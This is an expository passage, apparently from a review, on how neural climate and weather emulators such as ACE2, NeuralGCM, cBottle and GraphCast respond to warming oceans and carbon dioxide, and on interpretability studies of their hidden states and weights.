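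The AIMIP models did less well as a group. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) compared them with physics-based models given the observed SST. In the middle 90% of runs, land warmed by −0.28 to 1.18 K per 34 years in the neural models and by 0.63 to 1.06 K in the physics-based ones. The negative values come from Monthly Diffusion, in which land cooled slightly. Without it, the neural range is 0.26 to 1.24 K, still more than twice as wide as the physics-based range.

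NeuralGCM followed ERA5 closely, while ACE2.1 hardly warmed. ArchesWeather warmed by about the right amount, but partly through sudden jumps that began in the stratosphere at random times between 1981 and 1994. cBottle matched ERA5 until its training data ended, then fell back towards its long-term average. In 2015–2024, land temperatures in ACE2.1, cBottle and Monthly Diffusion were 0.85 to 1.1 K too low.

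Baxter and colleagues suggest that the spread may partly reflect how each model passes warming from sea to land. cBottle, for example, receives a constant in place of SST over land, while NeuralGCM's equations carry warm air from sea to land. The comparison cannot settle this, because the models also differ in their training, time steps and outputs. The spread also comes from both differences in design and chance differences in training, so it doesn't mean quite the same thing as the spread among physics-based models.

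For winds, the neural models agreed with one another about as well as the physics-based models did. However, a wave-like pattern of summer wind trends over the North Atlantic and Europe was stronger in ERA5 than in any run of any model, neural or physics-based, even though the neural models had this trend in their training data.

### A stratosphere that cools without a cause

Above about 15 km, extra carbon dioxide cools the air by radiating more heat to space, and the loss of ozone has cooled it further. None of the AIMIP models received carbon dioxide or ozone as an input, yet most of them reproduced the stratosphere's historical cooling trend. They had probably linked the cooling to the SST, which rose over the same years but did not cause it.

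A second example is the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which the winds high above the equator alternate between easterly and westerly in a cycle of roughly 28 months. Waves rising from below, not the SST, drive the cycle. For 1980–2014, cBottle's winds had a correlation of 0.98 with the real winds in every run, but for 2015–2024 the correlation was −0.1.

cBottle has no memory from one snapshot to the next, so it cannot carry such a cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues infer that it retrieved the stratospheric winds of each training month from that month's SST pattern. If so, leaving out carbon dioxide did not remove every clock, because the map of SST also identifies the month. The effect depends on the variable. cBottle's year-to-year changes in land temperature, with the trend removed, matched ERA5 at least as well after 2014 (0.87) as before (0.78), probably because the ocean really does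 influence them.

### Holding carbon dioxide fixed

The original ACE2 takes carbon dioxide as an input and reproduces the warming over land. To find out which input produces that warming, Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran the SHiELD-trained version with observed SST but held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level of 307 parts per million. The stratosphere stopped cooling, as expected from physics. However, much of the warming near the surface also disappeared, especially over land at high latitudes, which is physically unrealistic.

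Baxter and colleagues repeated the test on the version trained on ERA5, with 37 runs. The land no longer warmed, and the warming above the tropics fell to nearly zero. When physics-based models ran with the observed SST but with greenhouse gases and other outside influences held at preindustrial levels, their land still warmed by 0.60 K per 34 years, compared with 0.90 K in the full simulations. In those models, about two-thirds of the land warming therefore reaches the land through the ocean.

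A simple formula shows how both kinds of model can fit the same record. Let S be the warming of the ocean and C the rise in carbon dioxide and other influences, each scaled to go from 0 in 1981 to 1 in 2014. Suppose the land warming is

L = a · S + b · C

If S and C rise together, only the sum a + b affects the fit. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the land warms by 0.9 K, mostly because of the ocean, as in the physics-based models. With a = 0 and b = 0.9, the land also warms by 0.9 K, and the two versions agree in every year of the record. If C is set to zero, the land still warms by 0.6 K in the first version but doesn't warm at all in the second, which ACE2 resembles.

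The model matches the trend but produces it from the wrong input, which climate scientists call being right for the wrong reason, so it will go wrong as soon as ocean temperature and carbon dioxide stop rising together. The judgment that the input is wrong relies on physics-based models, since nobody has observed an Earth with a warming ocean and constant carbon dioxide.

Leaving out carbon dioxide does not reliably fix the problem. ACE2.1, which did not take carbon dioxide as an input, simulated hardly any warming over land, and Henn and colleagues think the missing input is probably why. But when Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained a version without carbon dioxide on the SHiELD output, it reproduced most of the warming. The training data and other changes to the model may also matter.

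ACE2 does not depend on the shortcut for everything. With carbon dioxide fixed, it kept 31% of the European wind trend on one measure and 68% on another, almost the same as the physics-based models (31% and 69%).

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. The historical record contains a single course of warming, in which the causes vary together, as Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*. A simulator can vary them separately. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) ran SHiELD with an ocean that warmed steadily and a carbon dioxide concentration that changed at random every 30 days. They added the output to the training data of a new version of ACE so that it could no longer use one input in place of the other. Because that version learns from SHiELD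 instead of ERA5, it inherits SHiELD's errors in representing the real atmosphere.

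## Simulations of a warmer ocean and higher carbon dioxide

Climate scientists have long used model experiments to separate the effect of a warmer ocean from that of higher carbon dioxide. They raise the sea surface temperature everywhere by 2 K or 4 K, leave carbon dioxide unchanged, and compare the result with an ordinary run.

### What physics-based models agree on

Physics-based models agree on several responses to this uniform warming, and theory explains them. For example, the air several kilometres above a tropical ocean warms more than the surface. A warmer ocean supplies more water vapour, which releases heat as it condenses in rising air.

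Land warms more than the sea for a related reason. Winds in the tropics even out temperature differences high up, so the upper air warms about as much over land as over the sea. In dry air, temperature falls by about 9.8 °C per kilometre of height, however warm the air is. So if the sea warms by 2 K and the upper air by 3 K, dry ground must also warm by about 3 K.

Global rainfall increases by about 3% per kelvin of warming. Air can hold 6–7% more vapour per kelvin, but condensation heats the atmosphere, so rainfall can increase only as fast as the atmosphere radiates that extra heat away.

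Researchers can't check these responses against observations, so, as Henn and colleagues note, the experiment has no definitive ground truth. The physics-based models also disagree on some points, such as how much sunlight clouds would reflect. A neural model may therefore be right even if it differs from one of them on clouds, but it is almost certainly wrong if it predicts that the continents cool.

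### Two degrees warmer in three models

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, ran this test on ACE2, cBottle and NeuralGCM, all trained on ERA5. They ran each model for ten years with a normal ocean and ten with an ocean 2 K warmer, choosing 2 K to stay closer to the training data. They compared the results with those of AM4, a physics-based atmosphere model from NOAA. In the table, "heaviest rain" means the wettest day in a thousand at each place between 30°S and 30°N.

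| Response to +2 K | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | warms more than the sea | warms more than the sea | warms in some places, cools in others | warms too little |
| Tropical upper air | warms more than the surface | warms more than the surface | warms about as much as the surface | warms about as much as the surface |
| Heaviest rain (% per K) | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
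| Net energy lost to space | increases | no output | increases, but less than in AM4 | decreases |

In ACE2 and cBottle, the average surface air temperature rose by less than the 2 K added to the ocean. The sea surface temperature that cBottle generates as an output also rose by less than 2 K.

cBottle's energy balance is its most serious fault. A stable climate loses more energy to space as it warms, which eventually stops the warming. In cBottle, reflected sunlight fell so much that the planet gained energy instead, so an ocean free to respond would go on warming without limit. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of ocean, cBottle's response was stable. Regional warming resembles El Niño, which is in the training data, whereas uniform warming resembles nothing there.

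All three models had trouble simulating the slow overturning of tropical air, which rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. ACE2 simulated it poorly even with today's ocean. With warming, the changes were much larger than AM4's, and some latitudes had a net flow of air through the ground.

### Why rainfall generalised better

All three models increased global rainfall by about as much as AM4 did. ACE2 and NeuralGCM also reproduced the pattern in which wet regions get wetter and dry regions drier. (cBottle has no evaporation output, so Zhang and Merlis could not test it.)

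They suggest that the networks could learn the increase in rain from today's weather, because the relations between temperature, humidity and rain hold on any day. ERA5 includes both warm and cool air, and warm air can hold more vapour. Tropical rain stays light until the air column holds about 50 mm of water, then increases steeply. If a warmer ocean makes the air moister, a network that has learned these two relations will produce more rain. ERA5 has no comparable examples for land temperature, since no two days in it differ mainly by a few degrees over the entire ocean.

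The agreement on total rainfall comes partly from errors that cancel. Warmer air needs more vapour before it rains hard, and in AM4 this threshold rose by roughly 10 mm. It rose about as much in NeuralGCM but less in ACE2 and cBottle, which produces too much rain. In the moistest columns of air, rain increased less in all three neural models than in AM4, which produces too little rain. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what limits global rainfall, especially since ACE2 and cBottle got the energy balance wrong.

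### Three AIMIP models that cooled the land

The eight AIMIP models, which received no carbon dioxide input, simulated 1978–2024 once with the ocean 2 K warmer and once with it 4 K warmer. Henn and colleagues found that the models differed far more in their responses to this warming than in their simulations of the actual period. ACE2.1, cBottle and Monthly Diffusion warmed the air over the ocean too little and cooled the land. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen warmed everywhere, but no more over land than over sea. Only DLESyM and the 1° version of NeuralGCM came fairly close to the physics-based reference. The reference was again AM4, so the two studies do not provide independent checks on it.

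Part of the disagreement may come from how each group filled in sea surface temperature over land, where it doesn't exist. cBottle's developers used a constant 290 K over land and didn't change it when they warmed the ocean. The ArchesWeather and Monthly Diffusion groups also left a constant land value unchanged. This can't be the whole explanation, because the land warmed in the two ArchesWeather models and cooled in Monthly Diffusion.

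DLESyM has no physical solver, so its success suggests that a purely neural model can pass the test, but the result is harder to interpret. Its developers filled in the input values over land by interpolating between oceans, then raised them by 2 K or 4 K along with the ocean values. A mask makes the network less likely to use the land values but doesn't prevent it, so some of the warming over land could have come directly from the input.

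### Cold forecasts in recent years

A mild version of the same shift has already happened, because networks trained mostly on the 1980s to 2010s now forecast the weather of a warmer decade. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined land temperatures in the northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025. Two-day forecasts were too cold by 0.35 K on average in FourCastNet (the spherical Fourier neural operator) and 0.26 K in Pangu-Weather. At nine days, the errors were 0.45 K and 0.07 K. The forecasts most resembled the climate of 15–20 years earlier. Repeating the weather from nine days before gave a climate with no such lag.

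The hottest tenth of FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts was 0.91 K too cold, while the coldest tenth had almost no bias. This is consistent with a pull towards the training data, in which temperatures as low as today's coldest tenth are two to three times as common as temperatures as high as today's hottest tenth. But the forecasts started from the American analysis, and Landsberg and Barnes scored them against ERA5, so a difference between the two datasets could explain some of the bias. Pangu-Weather's error also shrank with lead time, whereas a steady pull towards an older climate should make it grow.

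ACE2 takes carbon dioxide as an input, but its simulation of the winters of 1996–2010 was also 0.35 K too cold, with the largest bias in the regions and seasons that have warmed fastest. Its training data excluded those years but included the warmer years 2011–2019, so the bias is not only a failure to extrapolate.

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested weather models on a larger shift. They made ten-day forecasts from every day of three years:

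- 1955, about 1.4 K colder than 2023, from ERA5;
- 2023, from the operational analysis;
- 2049, about 1.5 K warmer than 2023, from a simulation that couples the IFS to an ocean model.

AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all made useful forecasts in all three climates, which suggests that the motions that produce day-to-day weather change little with warming. However, the AIFS forecasts for 2049 drifted cooler by 0.04 K per day, losing about a quarter of the temperature difference from 2023 after ten days. Pangu-Weather cooled by 0.07 K per day in 2049, but it also cooled by 0.03 K per day in the other two years, so its extra cooling in the warm climate was the same as that of AIFS. GraphCast seemed to have no drift, but only because excess cooling over land offset excess warming over tropical oceans.

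Some of the drift comes from missing inputs. None of the three models receives sea ice data, and all three cooled strongly over a part of the Southern Ocean where the simulation had lost its ice by 2049. The reference for 2049 may also make AIFS and GraphCast look more accurate than they are, because their developers fine-tuned them on IFS data.

More recent training data appear to remove most of the bias for the current climate. AIFS and GraphCast, fine-tuned on data up to 2020 and 2021, had no clear bias in global temperature in 2023. According to ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models*, version 1.1 of AIFS adds operational analyses up to January 2023. The live version of Google's WeatherNext 3 was trained on some data from 2026. This evidence is indirect because the bias was measured directly only in older models. The training data will also need continual updates as the climate warms.

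A forecaster can also correct a network while using it. *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026) tested Aurora on 54 years of data in chronological order. Aurora's errors were larger in periods when the climate had shifted further. A correction continually updated from recent errors reduced Aurora's errors most in those periods. The method requires the errors of earlier forecasts, so it can't correct a simulation of 2080.

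### Persistence and correlation

In Gavin's account of November 2026, emulators fail such tests because they learn correlations, such as the persistence of today's weather, and not physics.

Training does little to correct this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the air over a continent closes 1% of its gap to the temperature set by the ocean in each six-hour step. If the ocean suddenly warms by 4 K, the land will have adjusted almost completely after 100 days. In the training data, the gap is usually about 1 K, so a network that ignores the ocean makes an extra error of only 0.01 K per step. If the unavoidable error is 0.5 K, its RMSE rises from 0.5000 to 0.5001 K. Training hardly penalises the omission, but the network's simulated land would never warm in response to a warmer ocean.

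Persistence can't fully explain these failures. It would leave land temperatures unchanged, but three AIMIP models lowered them, and cBottle failed even though it has no previous state to persist from. Gavin's broader point about correlation explains these cases better. An ocean that is warmer everywhere is a combination of inputs absent from the networks' training data, and correlations in the record don't determine what should follow.

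Gavin adds that emulators can't yet simulate past climates such as the last ice age. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes a partial exception, an ocean emulator tested on the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight across the seasons differently than it does today. The emulator captured regional features of the change in upper-ocean temperature and did better than two simple baselines that predict the ocean directly from external conditions. But the researchers chose the mid-Holocene because its conditions stay within the range of the training data, and those of an ice age would not.

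### Training on several climates

One remedy is to train on a simulator run in several climates. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, coupled ACE2 to a slab ocean, a single well-mixed layer of water whose temperature T follows

ρ · C · h · dT/dt = F + Q

Here ρ and C are the density and heat capacity of water, h is the depth of the layer, and Q is the heat that currents bring, which the user prescribes. F is the net energy from the atmosphere, and ACE2 predicts its parts: sunlight, infrared radiation, evaporation and direct heating. The sea surface temperature can therefore respond to carbon dioxide.

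ACE2-SOM was trained on SHiELD simulations with one, two and four times the carbon dioxide level of 1997, then tested at three times that level. As in SHiELD, the land warmed more than the sea, the tropical upper air warmed most, and the heaviest rain increased by about 6% per kelvin. ACE2-SOM's map of surface warming was 25% closer to SHiELD's than that of a 400 km version of SHiELD that needs less computing power, and it used about 1/25 of the energy of that version. The test was fairly easy because three times the carbon dioxide lies between two levels in the training data.

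ACE2-SOM failed when carbon dioxide was abruptly quadrupled. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warms over years, slowed by the ocean. In ACE2-SOM, the ocean warmed at about the right speed, but the atmosphere shifted almost immediately to the climate it should have reached only years later. The atmosphere gained far more energy than had entered through its top and bottom, violating conservation of energy.

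The cause is again a correlation in the training data, where high carbon dioxide always came with a warm climate. To show this, Clark and colleagues held the atmosphere and surface fixed and changed only the carbon dioxide input. The infrared radiation that the ground emits depends on the ground's temperature, so it should have stayed the same, but in ACE2-SOM it changed. The ocean's warming was also realistic partly by luck, because large errors in the separate energy flows cancelled.

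In 2026, Clark and colleagues used the random carbon dioxide runs to break this correlation. In those runs, the concentration is

X = X₀ · 2ⁿ

where X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level and n is a new random number between −2 and 2 every 30 days. The values range from a quarter of the 1997 level to sixteen times it, while the ocean warms steadily by 1 K a year. The new version of ACE trained on 30 years of these runs, 30 years of historical simulation and 30 years of stable climates. That is 90 years in total, compared with 120 for ACE2-SOM.

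With the ocean 4 K warmer, the new model's map of warming differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22 K (RMSE), whereas an ACE2 trained only on SHiELD's historical runs wrongly cooled the land. After a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the new model's stratosphere cooled over about 60 days, as in SHiELD, while ACE2-SOM's took less than 15 days. The new model also reflected less sunlight over the oceans, as SHiELD does because its clouds thin, although the new model has no cloud variable. Clark and colleagues also trained the same network without the random runs. This version improved on the older models but responded too quickly to the quadrupling and had not reached the right climate after ten years.

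### Conserving energy

Clark and colleagues also tested whether forcing the model to conserve energy would be enough. After each step, a correction compares the change in the atmosphere's energy with the energy that crossed its boundaries, then adds the same small temperature change everywhere to remove the difference. The calculation allows for 1.13 W/m² of unexplained heating because SHiELD's own energy budget doesn't quite balance.

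Without the random runs, the correction slowed the false jump but did not remove it, because a model can conserve total energy and still predict the wrong flows or put the heat in the wrong place. A model trained on the random runs nearly conserved energy even without the correction. Energy conservation is therefore a useful test of a surrogate under new conditions, but here varied training data did far more to produce the right response.

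One of the new model's four 1,000-year runs shifted abruptly in year 506. The stratosphere dried out, and the surface then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years. The model's sea ice repeats the same cycle every year, and it has no inputs for methane or for aerosols, the fine particles that also affect climate.

Gavin wrote that no emulator yet has a climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide. This model is close to an exception because its ocean warms when the carbon dioxide concentration rises, but that sensitivity is SHiELD's and not an independent estimate.

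A related idea is to train emulators on ocean temperatures that vary almost at random in space as well as time. Gavin reports, without giving numbers, that unpublished results presented at a workshop in Seattle suggested these physically unrealistic patterns might help emulators separate cause from correlation. As with the random carbon dioxide runs, the training data must come from a simulator, because nobody can randomise the real ocean.

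### Hiding inputs during training

Researchers who want to keep training on ERA5 can instead stop the network from relying too much on any one input. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) randomly hid between 0 and 20 of the 43 input variables at each training step. The network still had to predict every variable, including the hidden ones, so it had to learn how each depends on the others.

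They combined this with a change in how the model represents temperature. Before each step, they subtracted the global average surface temperature from all eleven temperature fields and supplied the average as a separate input. If the world is 1 K warmer everywhere, the adjusted fields stay the same and only the average has an unfamiliar value.

Under the AIMIP rules, without carbon dioxide as an input, masking reduced the cold bias for 2015–2024 from 0.38 to 0.27 K. It also reduced the underestimate of the warming trend in those years from 0.28 to 0.18 K per decade. Both versions used the new temperature representation. Masking improved the long-term averages of 47 of 51 output fields, though the total water in the air moved further from ERA5. Most of the cold bias remains, so masking is a partial remedy even for the recent climate, which is a far milder test than an ocean 4 K warmer.

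### Keeping part of the physics

NeuralGCM did best in Zhang and Merlis's comparison and was one of the two best models in AIMIP, most likely because of its solver. Outside the tropics, the equations of motion tie the change of wind with height to the temperature contrast between low and high latitudes. When the tropical upper air warms most, that contrast grows and the high-altitude westerly winds must strengthen. These winds strengthened in NeuralGCM and AM4, while ACE2 and cBottle produced bands of stronger and weaker wind with no clear relation to today's winds. The comparison doesn't isolate the solver's effect, because NeuralGCM was also trained differently from the other models.

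NeuralGCM's solver doesn't guarantee a good climate. NeuralGCM's stratosphere cooled much more than AM4's. The model also became unstable with the warmed ocean that Zhang and Merlis gave to ACE2, so they used a different baseline period for it. The public version drifted and eventually failed on Nvidia processors, so they had to run it on Google's chips. Gavin reports that hybrid models are progressing more slowly than expected, partly because their learned components sometimes become unstable and partly because older climate models are written in Fortran, which is awkward to connect to neural networks.

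Physics can also be added to an emulator in smaller pieces. *FloeNet* (2026) describes a sea-ice emulator that conserves mass, and reports that building in physical understanding made it more accurate in colder and warmer climates. For carbon dioxide, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) calculated the heating of cloudless air with a conventional radiation scheme and added it to ACE's prediction at every six-hour step. They also redesigned the network so that its prediction for each place depended more on nearby conditions. With these changes and a prescribed ocean temperature, rain and evaporation responded as expected to a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. Clark and colleagues, who describe this work, note that the method omits the quick response of clouds, and that no one has yet shown it to work in long simulations in which the ocean can warm.

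## What the hidden states contain

ACE2's historical scores did not show that its warming over land depended on the carbon dioxide input, because such scores only compare a model's output with ERA5. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers inside the network to see how it arrives at that output. Two networks may score equally well on past storms, but one that forecasts a hurricane from moisture and rotating winds has some chance of working in unfamiliar ocean conditions, while one that relies on the date and location probably doesn't.

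A hidden value that rises and falls with storm strength may still have no effect on the forecast. To find out whether the network uses that value, researchers have to change it and run the forecast again.

### Sparse autoencoders step by step

The 512 numbers at each of GraphCast's mesh nodes are hard to interpret individually, because a single number may respond to several unrelated kinds of weather. To look for meaningful combinations of these numbers, MacMillan and Ouellette used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns.

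1. They ran GraphCast for one six-hour step from each of about 58,000 ERA5 states, covering 40 years, and saved the node vectors after the eighth of the 16 rounds of message passing. This gave 2.39 billion vectors v of 512 numbers each.
2. For each vector, an encoder computes 4,096 values, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero: α = Top₃₂( W_enc (v − b) ).
3. A decoder rebuilds the vector from those 32 values: v̂ = W_dec α + b.
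4. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b until v̂ is as close to v as possible.

Each of the 4,096 columns of W_dec is a pattern of 512 numbers, called a feature, and the matching entry of α is its activation. In a hypothetical example, the vector at a node under a hurricane in the evening might be the sum of the offset b, 5 times a cyclone feature, 2 times an evening feature and 30 smaller contributions. Training uses no weather labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what, if anything, each feature corresponds to.

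### Features that resemble weather

Some of the features MacMillan and Ouellette found follow the tropical rain belt or the daytime heating of deserts. Two follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice over the year, although GraphCast receives no sea-ice data. MacMillan and Ouellette infer that the network computes sea-ice extent from other variables, but they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast receives the date and the air temperature, which are enough for a rough guess at the ice edge.

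They also repeated the procedure on a GraphCast with random, untrained weights. Its features had daily and yearly cycles too, because the weather does, so a seasonal feature is not evidence that the network has learned anything. By eye, the trained network's features looked much more like weather patterns, while the random network's features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe.

For tropical cyclones they could measure the match. If A is the set of nodes that a feature marks as cyclone and M is the set inside real cyclones, the score is

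F1 = 2 · |A ∩ M| / ( |A| + |M| )

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48 on the years 2019–2021. The best of the 512 original numbers scored 0.01, about as good as guessing.

### Cyclone features on later storms

Liu, Li and colleagues tested such features more thoroughly in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026). They trained autoencoders on GraphCast's hidden states for 1979–2017, the model's training period, and compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Across 2,115 six-hourly time steps, the best feature had a median F1 of 0.512. Its activation also followed the pattern of low pressure around the storm, with a median rank correlation of 0.644.

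An F1 of about 0.5 is better than it sounds, because a storm with gales out to 250 km covers only about 16 mesh nodes and a feature displaced by one node loses much of its score. During Hurricane Dorian, the F1 reached 0.846 when the storm was strong but was low as the storm formed and as it weakened.

Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. The best feature's F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and in one of the five, different features best matched the storms' position and their pressure. "The cyclone feature" therefore depends partly on the particular training run. They also chose the best of 4,096 features using the same two years of data on which they report results, which inflates the result slightly.

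In the later rounds of message passing, the best feature matched the storm's position six hours ahead more closely than its current position, as one would expect of a network that gradually turns the present state into a forecast. Liu and colleagues describe all these matches as evidence of "correspondence rather than use".

### Reading unfinished forecasts

Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, observed the same change in whole weather maps. They took the hidden states of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather after each processor block and passed them to the model's own decoder, skipping the remaining blocks. Because the decoder expects the final hidden state, they first fitted a linear conversion from the intermediate state to the final one for each depth.

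In all three models the early blocks made broad, smooth corrections and the late blocks added fine detail. In GraphCast, the first blocks changed the 500 hPa height by up to about 30 m and the last ones by about 4 m. Winds and heights were close to geostrophic balance at large scales from the start, while smaller scales came into balance only in the later blocks.

GraphCast's encoder and decoder made part of the forecast on their own. With every processor block skipped, the model's squared error for most variables was 30–70% of the error from assuming that nothing changes. But the fitted conversion may do some of this forecasting, since it learned from the full model's 2020 forecasts, and the test dates are also from 2020.

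### Weather regimes in Aurora

A match between hidden states and physical features is easy to misread, as a study of Aurora shows. In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) trained simple linear classifiers on the encoder's output for ten time steps in July 2024. The classifiers told land from sea almost perfectly, but Aurora receives a land–sea map as an input, so the encoder only had to preserve it. The classifiers also detected 95% of temperatures above the 75th percentile, but 80% of those above the 99th. The lower figure might mean that Aurora represents rare heat poorly, or equally that the classifier had too few examples of rare heat to learn from.

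Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, asked whether the hidden states of a small version of Aurora fall into groups a meteorologist would recognise. They summarised each hidden state by its average and variability over the United States and looked for the directions in which these summaries varied most. The main direction, which accounted for 24.1% of the variance, separated winter from summer, but storm days and calm days overlapped.

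The seasons are the largest variation in the weather, so almost any summary of the weather would separate winter from summer. The overlap between storm and calm days is also weak evidence that Aurora lacks a representation of storms, because there were only 17 storm days and 30 calm days, and a storm fills a small part of the region over which the researchers averaged.

Researchers traced Aurora's internal response to the Great Storm of 1987 back to the input maps. The most relevant points lay along the storm's fronts and around its centre. Hiding the most relevant 1% of points changed the pressure forecast over Europe 3.31 times as much as hiding a random 1%. This is a causal test, but it is easy to pass because the random points were scattered over the whole North Atlantic sector. Hiding almost any cluster of points near the storm might have had a larger effect than hiding those random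 points.

### Changing a feature during a forecast

MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether GraphCast uses its cyclone feature, feature 3243, by changing it during ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida starting on 28 August 2021. At every six-hour step they multiplied the feature's activation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Higher factors produced stronger storms. At 1.5 the storm grew without limit, but at the other settings it followed roughly the same path and died out over land.

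At moderate settings, the winds around the storm also stayed in balance with the pressure field. MacMillan and Ouellette caution that this may be because later layers can repair a disturbed state, rather than because the feature itself contains a complete concept of a cyclone.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder with stricter controls. They first examined features that stay on the same mesh nodes when the whole atmosphere is rotated eastwards, and so have no meteorological meaning. Removing one of them raised GraphCast's two-day error in the 500 hPa height by 19%, while removing an ordinary feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect. Most of the other mesh-bound features mattered less, but this case shows that a network can depend on something that corresponds to no physical quantity.

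They then turned to two features that accompany rising air (convection) and low-level rotation (vorticity), in seven cyclones that strengthened rapidly. Within 1,500 km of each storm, they replaced the activation f with

f′ = f + (s − 1) · max(f − f₀, 0)

where f₀ is the usual activation at that place and season without a storm. Setting s to 0 removes the storm's excess, and values above 1 amplify it. Removing the excess made the forecast storms deepen less, by a median of 2.5 hPa for convection and 3.0 hPa for rotation. Control features gave less than 0.1 hPa. However, inside the storms the controls were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so removing their excess barely disturbed the network.

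Amplification reduced GraphCast's error in central pressure by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for rotation, but only when the best s for each storm was chosen in hindsight. The table gives the errors in hPa when each storm's s is chosen using the other six storms. The bias correction adds the average error of the other six forecasts and doesn't change the network.

| Forecast | Haishen 2020 | Haiyan 2013 | Wilma 2005 | Median of seven storms |
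|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4.9 | 1.8 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 12.9 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| Rotation feature amplified | 3.9 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Bias correction | 2.7 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.3 |

The convection feature made the typical forecast worse, and the rotation feature did about as well as simple arithmetic. The reference is ERA5, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa too high, so even a perfect score would not mean that the forecast strength was correct. The experiment is better evidence that GraphCast uses these features than that adjusting them is worthwhile.

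### Editing the weights of climate emulators

A change to a model's weights is permanent, so it doesn't have to be repeated at every step as a change to a hidden state does. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute used language-model agents to look for useful weight changes without retraining.

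The agents first built a map by multiplying one group of weights at a time by 0.9, running a single forecast step and comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size. Scaling a typical group had a larger effect than a random change in 9 of 20 model components, a similar effect in 6 and a smaller one in 5.

Altering each weight group in ACE2 produced a recognisable pattern of changes after six hours, which recurred on other dates. But random changes to a group also produced repeatable patterns, so a pattern doesn't identify a physical process. Before running ACE2 for a year with altered weights, the team wrote down 41 predictions based on the map of these patterns. Twelve passed every check, compared with an average of 4.7 when the predictions were shuffled among the weight groups. Within a month, the effects of four of the six edits the team tracked no longer resembled their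 six-hour patterns.

The team then tried to repair known faults, with partial success in three models.

- **NeuralGCM.** The 1.4° version broke down after about four months because winds near the top of the model grew out of control. Halving the six columns of weights that adjust those winds, together with a pressure correction from the model's developers, kept runs going for 5 to 11 years. Random changes of the same size to these columns did not prevent the instability. One of the six edited runs from 1995 developed an unrealistically cold polar stratosphere.
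- **DLESyM.** This model couples a neural atmosphere to a neural ocean, and its Arctic was 5.8–7.1 K too warm. Swapping in another ocean network removed most of the error, which located the fault. Edits to the original ocean network's decoder then reduced the global error in near-surface temperature by 35–38%. All the test runs lay within the training years, and each failed between 9 and 26 of 80 climate checks.
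- **Pangu-Weather.** The model drifts colder with every step. Smoothing ERA5 before using it as the starting state reproduced most of the extra cooling, so the model's own blurred forecasts appear to cause much of the drift. An edit to 6,144 weights in the output layer reduced the cold bias after 60 days from 2.09 to 0.78 K.

For Pangu-Weather, simply adding the same small warming after every step reduced the drift more than the edit did. In ten-day forecasts for 2020–2023, the median reduction was 42% with the constant warming and 27% with the edit. For 1957–1960, the reductions were 59% and 56%. A smaller bias therefore doesn't mean that an edit has fixed the cause.

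No edit to any of seven weather models, including Aurora, GraphCast and WeatherNext 2, met the study's criterion for improving ten-day forecasts. The best edit to Aurora lowered the average error by 0.79%. Blending the forecast with its starting state lowered the error by 4.15%, since this damps the forecast, which tends to reduce RMSE.

The checks on the agents were fairly strict. The researchers set the questions and proposed most of the hypotheses. For each confirmatory test, one agent fixed the predictions, another scored them, and a third reviewed the procedure before the runs started. Other groups among the co-authors reran selected simulations on separate computers, but nobody outside the team has repeated the work yet.

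### Hidden states in unfamiliar conditions

Inspecting hidden states could help most where there are no observations to check a forecast against. Researchers ran ACE2 with a La Niña ocean and replaced the output of one part of the network with the values from an El Niño run. Replacing the values on the direct link from input to decoder reproduced 55% of the difference in tropical air temperature between the two runs. The same method could trace how carbon dioxide warms the land in ACE2, and perhaps suggest which part of the network to retrain.

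Looking at single steps can miss a model's dependence on carbon dioxide. Changing the carbon dioxide input barely affected a six-hour ACE2 forecast, but in the version trained on SHiELD output, holding carbon dioxide fixed removed about 86% of the 1995–2014 trend in 500 hPa height. Researchers found this dependence by changing an input, without examining any hidden state. So far, inspecting hidden states has not revealed a failure in a warmer climate that such simple experiments had missed.

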